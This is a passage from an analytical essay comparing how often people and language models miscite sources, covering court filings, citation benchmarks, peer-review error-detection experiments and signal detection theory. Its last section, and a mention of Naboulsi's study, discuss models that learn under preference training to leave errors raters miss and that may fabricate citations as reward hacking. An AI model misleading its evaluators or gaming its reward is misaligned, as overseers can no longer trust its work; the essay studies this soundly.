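Opposing lawyers have more reason than peer reviewers to look for wrong quotations, because finding one may win them the case. They also usually have a subscription to a database that contains the cited decisions. Jordan Rothman, a lawyer who writes for Above the Law, calls adversaries the "first line of defense" against authorities that don't really support a point. Judges also check citations. Early in Rothman's career, a judge used a footnote to point out a bad citation in his team's brief. Rothman found that the case did support the point, but on a different page.

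Opposing lawyers can be very thorough in checking citations. David Lat, who writes about the legal profession, quotes a reply brief that begins by warning the court about the other side's apparently AI-generated citations and comes with a table of the errors. But opposing lawyers can also miss even an invented case. In a dispute described by the Daily Journal, a lawyer copied an invented case from the other side into a draft order without looking it up, and the judge signed the order.

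Opposing lawyers look for errors that help them win, and often ignore a misspelled name or a page number that is off by one. Even errors that would help them can go uncorrected. In a 2011 case about background checks at NASA, a trade group told the Supreme Court that more than 88% of American companies run such checks, and the justices repeated the figure in a unanimous opinion. Seven of the eight outside briefs supported the other side, yet the figure went uncorrected until a law professor noticed that it had no source. The trade group could not provide one when ProPublica asked.

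The quality of review also varies from court to court. Appeals courts have law clerks trained to check citations, while Alsbrook describes county judges who may have a clerk for a few hours a week every few months. Some parties represent themselves and can't afford the commercial databases. The lawyer who signs the brief is supposed to catch the errors first. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal wrote that no filing should contain a citation, from AI "or any other source", that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified.

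Briefs have one clear advantage over journal articles as a comparison for language models. When a brief is filed, its lawyers have checked it, but the opponent and the judge have not. An error rate for briefs would therefore be closer to the rate at which people make errors, and fairer to compare with a model's unedited output, than the journal figure of one in six.

Briefs also have drawbacks as evidence. Lawyers write to persuade, and some deliberately overstate what a case supports, so their errors are a poor guide to honest mistakes. Whether a case supports a point is often arguable, because lawyers reason by analogy and, as Verma notes, two passages can discuss the same doctrine yet support different claims. The public record of detection is also incomplete, because an opponent who doesn't mention an error may have missed it or decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

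For now, the journal studies are the better baseline because they contain usable numbers. Measuring detection in court would be a harder test of the claim that models' errors are harder to detect. A peer reviewer who misses a model's misquotation may never have opened the source, while an opposing lawyer has a reason to attack the citation and is much more likely to have opened the case.

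## How often language models miscite, and in what ways

Language models invent references far more often than people do, although the best models of late 2026 almost never do it in some kinds of work. Whether they misrepresent real sources more often than people do is much less clear, because the result depends heavily on who checks the citations and how.

### References invented from memory

Liu and colleagues tested eight ChatGPT models with drafting prompts modelled on documents in which courts had found AI-generated citations. Each model had been the free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were to non-existent or mismatched cases. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

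Newer models also cite less famous cases, which take longer to check. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. The obscurity of the cases doesn't obviously explain why errors rose again, since the GPT-4o family cited the most obscure cases but had the lowest error rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so someone checking a GPT-5.1 draft has more cases to look up than with GPT-4o, and a larger share of the citations contain errors.

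*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates of invention for academic references. Across 13 models, nearly all from 2025, the rates ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. GPT-5 invented 51% of its references, nearly eight times the rate that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1 in legal documents.

Most of that gap probably comes from the task. Each prompt named one of 40 fields of computer science and asked for 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format. A model drafting a brief can leave a point without a citation or return to a well-known case, but a model filling a list has to keep adding references after it runs out of papers it can recall. The length of the list made no consistent difference, so the demand for a list may matter more than its size. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking for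 citations sharply raised fabrication in open models that had been through the later stages of training, and did so more than asking for a longer answer. It remains unproven whether the rewards used in training cause this.

The rates also depend on the fields and dates chosen. The average ran from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. Among references that the models dated to 2000, 28% were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, by which time most of the models' training data had ended. The upper end of the range comes partly from small models that few people would use to write a paper. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of rates in ordinary use.

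Their rates are too low in one respect, because their software compared only titles and so counted a real title with invented authors as valid. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues checked the other details too. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models, without web search, to supply it. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the list of authors was wrong 48% of the time. In most of these cases, the model got the first author right and made up the others.

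In the same test, the share of invented references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and it was still 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. However, the passages were hard. In 50 of the 69, the published paper had contained a fabricated reference at that point, and there may have been no real paper that fitted well.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. When it did give one, it invented 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, seldom declined and invented 13.0%. Opus 4.8 therefore did better when the rate is a share of all responses, but worse when it is a share of the references actually given. For someone who would otherwise paste an invented reference into a paper, a refusal is better.

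Newer models look far better in a November 2026 test of Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models the facts of decided cases and checked whether the statute sections they cited from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. But one small open model from Nvidia invented 53% of the sections it cited.

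Inventing a section of a statute is harder than inventing a paper, though, because a code numbers its sections in order and a wrong guess within the right range will usually match a section that exists. How well the models' citations match the court's is a better sign of how much they recall. Akarajaradwong and colleagues scored this overlap from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model cited exactly the sections the court did. Nearly all the commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 from memory. Citing a different section isn't always a mistake, since related law may also apply, but even models that invent no sections often miss the provisions that decided the case.

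### Links from models that search the web

Most chatbots can now search the web before they answer, and their citations are usually links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links given by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as hallucinated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had never saved a copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of the links were hallucinated.

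Research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But the sample contained only two agents. Google's had a rate of 13.3% and supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary search models. The higher combined rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than agents in general.

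Such links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers. For GPT-5.1, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Invented links are also uncommon in everyday use, making up 1% to 2% of cited links in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a study of chat histories donated by users and of new runs with newer models.

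### Real sources that do not support the claim

The best-known figures come from law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested leading legal research tools and reported hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. These tools retrieve documents from a legal database before the model writes its answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it, so an answer could count even if every case in it was real. Naboulsi makes a quotation error by listing the 17% to 33% among the rates at which language models fabricate citations.

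*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. The EBU and BBC found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers. Such problems appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of the answers from each of the others. If all four answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%.

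Wiki Education, which brings new editors to Wikipedia, ran 3,078 of their articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, and about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking them. Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, according to a summary by Takapapatapaka, a reader on the forum Lemmy. But Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two-thirds failed verification. They contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant-looking sources, but the sources did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

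That is far worse than anything in the journal studies, but new editors using whatever chatbot they had at hand are very different from medical researchers. The result also doesn't reflect good practice with AI. A later Wiki Education post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, recommends using AI to look for sources and to comment on a draft, but not to write one.

Research agents still miscite often, even though they open the pages they cite. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports from web sources and used another model to compare each cited statement with its source. For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements.

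Some of the remaining 23% to 61% may not be errors by the models. When a passage had one citation at the end, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own. A sentence of the model's own commentary would then count as a false claim about the source. The judging model also had to fail statements in uncertain cases. Both choices raise the measured error rate, and the judge's own mistakes could raise or lower it.

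*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured rate of unsupported citations depends heavily on the checker. Five automated checkers, run on the same set of answers to scientific questions, flagged from about 3% to about 18% of citations as unsupported. On a separate set of claims that people had already labelled, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the citations that had support, while the most lenient accepted almost half of those that had none. Neither end of the range is a safe estimate, and readers can't use rates from different checkers to determine which model cites more accurately.

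### Whether search has changed the kind of error

Search has made invented sources rarer, so misread sources make up a larger share of the errors that remain. In Onweller and colleagues' test, at most 6% of a commercial model's links failed, whereas at least 23% of its statements lacked support. The larger share does not show that models misread sources more often than before, because it would grow even if the number of misreadings stayed the same.

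To show that search creates new misreadings, researchers would have to run the same model on the same task with and without search and count both kinds of error. The Thai test comes closest to this, and its results count against the claim. The commercial models cited the court's sections more accurately with a tool that searched the statutes, scoring 0.46 to 0.66, than they did from memory. When the researchers gave them the right sections, they scored 0.86 to 0.92. The errors with search therefore came mostly from not finding the right law, and a citation to the wrong provision can still look correct.

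One result points the other way. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and page visits from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's statements that had support fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have read too many. If so, a little searching helps, but a lot may add quotation errors, at least in models from early 2026.

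Chatbots that search the web can also make claims that don't come from the pages they found. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, 15% to 20% or more of the claims had no support in any page the chatbot had cited or retrieved, and these claims were less accurate on average. The chatbot had probably written them from memory and mixed them with claims it had looked up.

### Invented references in print

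Before their test of 26 models, Topaz and colleagues carried out the biomedical audit, published in *The Lancet*, that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, add that these appeared in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

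Another 28.5 million references had no identifier, so the audit did not verify them. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Badalova and Mayr compare with the audit, instead measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models. They estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025 across four large collections of papers. Their rate for PubMed Central, which Topaz and colleagues also used, was 0.27%, about 65 times the audit's. Anything besides hallucination that made titles harder to match would inflate their estimate, and İlter's recheck of his own survey papers shows that a count of untraceable references can be badly misleading. The true rate is probably between theirs and the audit's.

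Even the higher estimate is far below the rates at which models invent references. Topaz and colleagues mention an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing, so most authors who write with a model evidently either find their references elsewhere or check that they exist.

Computer scientists seem to be less careful, or at least they have been caught more often. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading language-processing conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its branches. They found a non-existent reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Over half of those 275 came from the last conference of the year. The count is a minimum, because they looked mainly at references that mentioned ACL venues or the preprint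 server arXiv. They caution that some authors may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organisers of ACL's 2026 conference then checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent work in more than 100.

People also cite works that don't exist, and some of these references predate chatbots. Xu and colleagues ran their citation checker on 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences and had 16 assistants spend a month on the 2,530 references it flagged. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers contained at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. One wrong entry for a well-known paper appeared in 16 different articles, apparently because authors copied it from each other. A security paper from 2022 cited a conference talk that is not in the conference's proceedings.

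The same data give the closest to a fair comparison for invented references, because Xu and colleagues used one checker on both the models and the printed papers. Half of the models' references were invalid, compared with 739 of about 2.2 million in print (0.03%). If people made all 739, and authors and reviewers had removed 99 out of every 100 such references before printing, the original human rate would have been about 3%, well below the 14% of the best model in that test.

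### AI errors in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. It listed an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill. Liu and colleagues combined the database with cases they collected and counted over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations by early 2026.

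We can't calculate an error rate from these totals because nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI. Charlotin's database also contains only errors that somebody noticed and a judge then discussed. An invented case is much easier to notice than a misstated holding, so such a list would contain mostly invented cases even if misstated holdings were more common. Its entries do separate fabricated from misrepresented material. The entry for one Maryland case from January 2026 lists two fabricated items and four misrepresented ones.

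Stanford CIS, a centre for research on law and the internet, examined 114 American cases in which lawyers had filed documents containing citation errors from language models. The lawyers overwhelmingly practised alone or in small firms. Lawyers in large firms may use the tools more carefully, or their colleagues may catch invented cases before the other side sees them.

Charlotin's table records the party that used AI, the tool, the nature of the error and the penalty, but not who first noticed the error. Liu and colleagues say that when the filer doesn't check, the work falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges, and their examples include some of each. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, the plaintiff's reply to a motion pointed out a quotation error, in which the defendant's lawyer had cited a real defamation case for something it does not say. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, the court's order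 dealt with an invented case, *Graham v. Nyquist*. These examples show that reviewers can catch both quotation errors and invented cases, but not how often they do.

### People and models compared

The table sets the human and model rates side by side. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Kind of error | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference, science | 0.03% of printed references at AI and security conferences, 2020–25, some probably from AI (Xu and colleagues) | 14% to 95% in computer science, mostly 2025 models (Xu and colleagues); 35% in biomedicine, 2026 models without search (Topaz and colleagues) |
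| Non-existent or mismatched court case | – | About 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 (Liu and colleagues) |
| Invented section of a statute | – | 0% to 53%, from memory (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) |
| Invented web link | – | 3% to 13% in tests of 2024–25 systems (Rao and colleagues); 1% to 2% in a later study that included users' own chats |
| Wrong authors for a real paper | – | 48% in biomedicine, without search (Topaz and colleagues) |
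| Quotation error, science | 16.9% of quotations in medical journals (Baethge and Jergas) | 3% to 18% of citations, depending on the checker (Goo and colleagues) |
| Quotation error, law | – | 17% to 33% of answers, including other mistakes about the law (Magesh and colleagues) |
| Quotation error, other subjects | 24% of citations in history journals (Cumberledge and colleagues) | 23% to 61% of cited statements in web reports, commercial models (Onweller and colleagues) |

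Only the row on quotation errors in science has even loosely comparable figures for humans and models, and those figures overlap. But the human figure comes from printed articles that specialists checked against the whole source, while the model figure comes from unedited answers that software checked against a retrieved passage. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that models misquote more or less than researchers do.

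The 16.9% cannot be meaningfully compared with the fabrication rates in other rows, because it counts misquoted sources and they do not. A brief that cited only real cases would score 0% on the Princeton test even if it misstated every one of them. Ignoring this difference in what the rates count would make GPT-4o, at 1.23%, look almost fourteen times as accurate as a medical researcher. It would also make GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, look three times as bad as the researcher, based on its 51% rate in computer science.

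## What makes an error hard to detect

A misquotation that one reviewer spots at once can be invisible to another. A stroke specialist might remember that the study of night-shift nurses measured only blood pressure. An editor from another field would have to open the paper to find out, and might have neither the time nor a subscription. An error therefore has no detection rate of its own. The rate also depends on the reviewer and the circumstances:

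detection rate = probability that this reviewer reports this error under these conditions

The rate at which reviewers detect errors depends on how much time they have, which sources they can use, how well they know the subject, and how many errors they expect to find. Showing that preference training makes errors harder to detect requires comparing two such rates, with the same reviewers and conditions for both.

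### Failing to see an error and hesitating to object

A reviewer who lets an error pass may have seen nothing wrong, or may have had doubts and kept quiet. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two cases. It assumes that every citation arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong citations arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct citations arouse more than some wrong ones.

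The usual version of the theory treats both sets of suspicions as bell curves of equal width. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong from right. The criterion measures how much suspicion the reviewer needs before objecting. A researcher can calculate both from the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct citations that the reviewer objects to:

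d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose that Anna and Ben each review a manuscript with 20 wrong citations and 100 correct ones.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations flagged, out of 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct citations flagged, out of 100 | 20 | 1 |
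| d′ | 0.32 | 1.80 |
| Criterion | 0.68 | 1.43 |

Anna and Ben both miss 70% of the errors. Anna is close to guessing, while Ben can tell wrong citations from right ones fairly well but objects only when he is nearly certain. He would catch about 17 of the 20 errors if he objected as freely as Anna. If she objected as rarely as he does, she would catch almost none. An editor could improve Ben's reviews by asking him to mention smaller doubts, but Anna needs the sources, more time or more knowledge of the field.

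Fluent prose could hide errors in two ways. It might make wrong citations look more like correct ones, which lowers d′, or it might make reviewers reluctant to object to anything, which raises the criterion and would also reduce their false alarms. Researchers who count only misses can't tell which has happened.

### Planted errors in peer review

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's editor, reported the results a year before the full study came out. Of the 221 reviewers who responded, half found two errors or fewer, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor asking some to sign their reports made a difference to the number of errors they reported.

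A larger experiment at the same journal produced similar numbers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer was to assess the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine. Training had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

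Reviewers can miss even an error that undermines the whole paper. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that when Baxt and colleagues sent out a fictitious manuscript, 68% of the reviewers failed to realise that its results did not support its conclusions.

These rates depend on both what reviewers noticed and what they chose to report. In Schroter and colleagues' experiment, reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with under 40% of the others. Finding the flaw may have led them to reject the paper, or strict reviewers may both reject more papers and list more faults. Counting reviewers' unfounded objections too would help separate these explanations.

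Detection rates also depend on which errors researchers plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately, so the researchers had to delete text as well as alter it to make harder ones. The best system then caught 71 of the 100, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. If researchers keep adjusting errors until reviewers miss some, the detection rate can't be applied to errors that writers make naturally.

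### Planted citation errors

Apparently nobody has planted quotation errors in a manuscript and measured how many human peer reviewers catch. The detection rate would probably be lower than the quarter to a third found at the BMJ, because a careful reader can spot biased randomisation in the manuscript but can find most quotation errors only by opening the source.

Few reviewers seem to do that. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fabricated one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers assessed each paper. The detection rate is again unknown, because nobody counted the fabricated references that reviewers caught.

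The evidence on AI reviewers is better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, including 45 citation errors in each field. Subtle citation errors slightly changed a number taken from the source, clear ones credited the source with a method it did not use, and blatant ones reversed its conclusion. The table gives the detection rates for four AI reviewers given the same detailed instructions. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and download papers. Skepthical is a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to open every cited paper it checks.

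| AI reviewer | Citation errors, astrophysics | Numerical errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning | Numerical errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 58% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 58% | 84% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 60% | 87% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 53% | 91% |

In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught most of the numerical errors but fewer than one in five of the citation errors. It could find the numerical errors by checking whether the paper was consistent with itself. Skepthical did much better on citation errors because it read the cited sources, which Claude Code could have downloaded but never did.

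In machine learning, opening the sources gave no advantage. Zubeldia and colleagues found that general knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 machine-learning citation errors, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics, and the models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. A reviewer's knowledge can therefore partly replace access to the source. Detailed instructions also helped Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 13% of the machine-learning citation errors with a one-sentence request for a referee report and 58% with the detailed instructions.

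We can't calculate d′ from these results, because calculating it requires the share of correct statements that a reviewer objected to. Zubeldia and colleagues report a "false positive rate", but it is the share of a reviewer's objections that were unfounded.

Other planted miscitations are probably easier to catch. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a test of an AI auditor on five planted miscitations, each made by replacing a correct reference with another from the same reference list. The replacement is often about something else, which should be easier to notice than a slightly altered number.

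### Why reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first showed this prevalence effect in 2005, in experiments where people searched for a target among other objects. As the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

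A change of criterion explains at least part of this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and wrongly called fewer healthy cells cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made this slightly worse, because they all shared the same bias. Adding reviewers should work better for a journal, because an editor can act on a single reviewer's objection.

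For a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, a stricter criterion is the right response to rare errors. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold, measured from the average suspicion that a correct citation arouses, is

threshold = d′/2 + ln(share of correct citations / share of wrong citations) / d′

With a d′ of 2 and 17 wrong citations in 100, a reviewer who follows this rule misses 42% of the errors. With 2 wrong citations in 100, the same reviewer misses 83%, although each error is just as easy to tell from a correct citation. The number of missed errors still falls, from about 7.1 to 1.7 per 100 citations.

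The criterion may not be the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for common or rare targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If reviewers miss errors for the same reason, asking them to object more readily would not help much, because they cannot object to errors they did not notice.

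The proofreading experiment in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) is closer to what reviewers do. Ahr asked 216 students to mark typing errors in 15 pages of a book about Canada. In the first ten pages, students with 6 errors per five pages caught 71% of them, students with 30 caught 86%, and students with 120 caught 79%. Students in the groups with the fewest and the most errors wrongly marked about five words each, so those with more errors don't seem to have become more willing to mark words as errors.

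For the last five pages, Ahr split every group and gave each student 6, 30 or 120 errors. The students caught on average 75%, 74% and 80% respectively, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. The number of errors they had met in the first ten pages made no significant difference either. The prevalence effect therefore looks weaker and less certain in reading than in visual search. Typing errors are also visible on the page, unlike most quotation errors.

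Reviewers can also respond to rare errors by checking less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The reviewer weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of missing an error. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, fixing an error takes 10 minutes, and a missed error costs 600 minutes later on. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that level, the best time to spend is

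checking time = κ × ln(share of drafts with an error / 0.85%)

If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each and will miss 8% of the errors. If 2% do, the reviewer should spend about 4 minutes and will miss 42%. In both cases, an error remains in about 0.85% of drafts. More accurate drafts save the reviewer time, but the finished work is no more accurate until errors become so rare that checking stops being worthwhile. This result depends on reviewers knowing the error rate and searching at a steady pace.

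Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked the figures in short business briefs. When told the true error rate of the drafts, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. As the stated rate rose, the reviewer switched abruptly from checking nothing to checking everything, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. The test doesn't show how professionals behave when they check AI drafts.

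If a model makes fewer errors than people do, reviewers may miss a larger share of the model's errors because they encounter them less often. The same can happen if reviewers merely believe the model is more accurate. A higher miss rate for the model's text would then not be evidence that its prose makes errors harder to notice.

### Which errors count as camouflaged

An error is camouflaged when the surrounding text makes reviewers less likely to detect it, with the kind of error, its severity and the conditions of review held equal. In one of the appellate briefs that Liu and colleagues examined, a lawyer had written page 67 instead of page 68. A reviewer would hardly ever notice this error, which is almost harmless. It is hard to detect but not camouflaged, because rewriting the paragraph around it would not make it easier or harder to find.

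The sentence about nurses and strokes is more serious, but it isn't camouflaged either, because it looks equally plausible whoever wrote it. The surrounding prose could still camouflage errors if reviewers don't open the source because the writing looks careful.

In a third, invented example, a paragraph states that 38% of night nurses develop high blood pressure, a figure that comes from no source. One group of reviewers reads the figure in fluent prose and another reads it in clumsy prose, with the same time and access to sources. Suppose 12 of 20 reviewers question the figure in the clumsy version and only 7 of 20 in the fluent one. If chance can't explain the gap, the fluent prose has camouflaged the error. The result could also go the other way, since reviewers distracted by bad grammar may overlook a number.

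An experiment from 2010 suggests that reviewers miss more errors when they like the surrounding text. Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a report on an invented clinical trial, with the same methods section and the same planted errors. The trial found a difference between the treatments in one version and none in the other. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed the reports. They reported an average of 0.85 errors in the version with no difference and 0.41 in the version with a positive result. They also rated the identical methods section higher in the positive version.

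That effect is large and fits the definition of camouflage. But the two versions differed in the trial's result, not in the quality of the writing, and people wrote both. We also can't tell whether the reviewers of the positive version overlooked the errors or forgave them.

Predictable wording can also hide small slips. In a reading experiment, 102 native English speakers were less likely to notice two swapped letters in a word when the rest of the sentence made that word easy to predict. Language models tend to choose predictable words, so their text might hide some errors too. However, readers may process a false claim about a source differently from a misspelling.

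### What a direct comparison would need

To find out whether reviewers miss more errors in a model's text, a researcher could ask people and a model to write short passages on the same topics from the same sources. The researcher would correct any existing errors, then plant the same new ones in both sets, such as a reversed finding or a changed percentage. Each passage would contain the same number of errors, because otherwise the prevalence effect could distort the result. For each topic, reviewers would see either the human's or the model's passage, chosen at random, without knowing who wrote it. They would all have the same amount of time and the same access to the sources.

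The researcher would also count objections to correct citations, to see whether any difference came from d′ or from the criterion. If reviewers miss 70% of the errors in human text and 80% in model text, the study would need about 290 judgements of planted errors for each kind of text to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same reviewer tend to be similar.

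This design tests whether the model's prose makes errors harder to detect, but not whether models make subtler errors than people do. To test that, the researcher would have to collect natural errors from both and match them by type and severity. Matching would be difficult, since the raters in Jergas and Baethge's review barely agreed on which errors were minor. To attribute any difference to preference training in particular, the researcher would also have to compare versions of the model with and without it, as one disputed experiment on misleading answers did.

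No published study seems to have compared matched human and model errors in this way. Emerson and colleagues came closest in design, placing the same errors in two settings. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a similar test that plants the same kinds of error in papers from prestigious or obscure institutions. But its reviewers are language models, and it varies the authors' affiliations instead of the prose.

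Keeping reviewers from guessing whether a person or a model wrote a passage may also be hard. Most people are poor at telling the two apart. In a study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, where random guessing would give 50%. People who often use chatbots for writing can do far better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports high accuracy for five such people, who judged human and AI articles paired by title. The researcher could ask reviewers at the end who they think wrote each passage, and check whether those who guessed correctly missed more or fewer errors.

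## Why training on approval might hide errors

Preference training rewards a model for outputs that raters approve of, and raters sometimes approve of an error because they haven't noticed it. Some researchers therefore expect the training to leave errors that people find hard to detect, a prediction that Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested on human evaluators. The argument has four steps:

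1. Raters miss some errors.
2. The text partly predicts which errors they miss.
3. Training makes the model less likely to produce outputs that raters mark down.
4. The errors that remain are therefore disproportionately those that raters miss.

### Which errors raters miss

Reviewers for the BMJ found only about a third of the major errors in their test papers, so paid raters are likely to miss some errors too. Hiring specialists and giving them more time would help, but opening sources is slow, and a reward model may need ratings for tens of thousands of prompts. People can also pay little attention to their own ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

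A sceptic can accept all this and reply that raters miss errors at random. If a tired rater is equally likely to overlook any error, training would penalise every error equally on average and reduce all of them alike. Random mistakes also do limited damage to the reward model. Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels before the reward signal halved.

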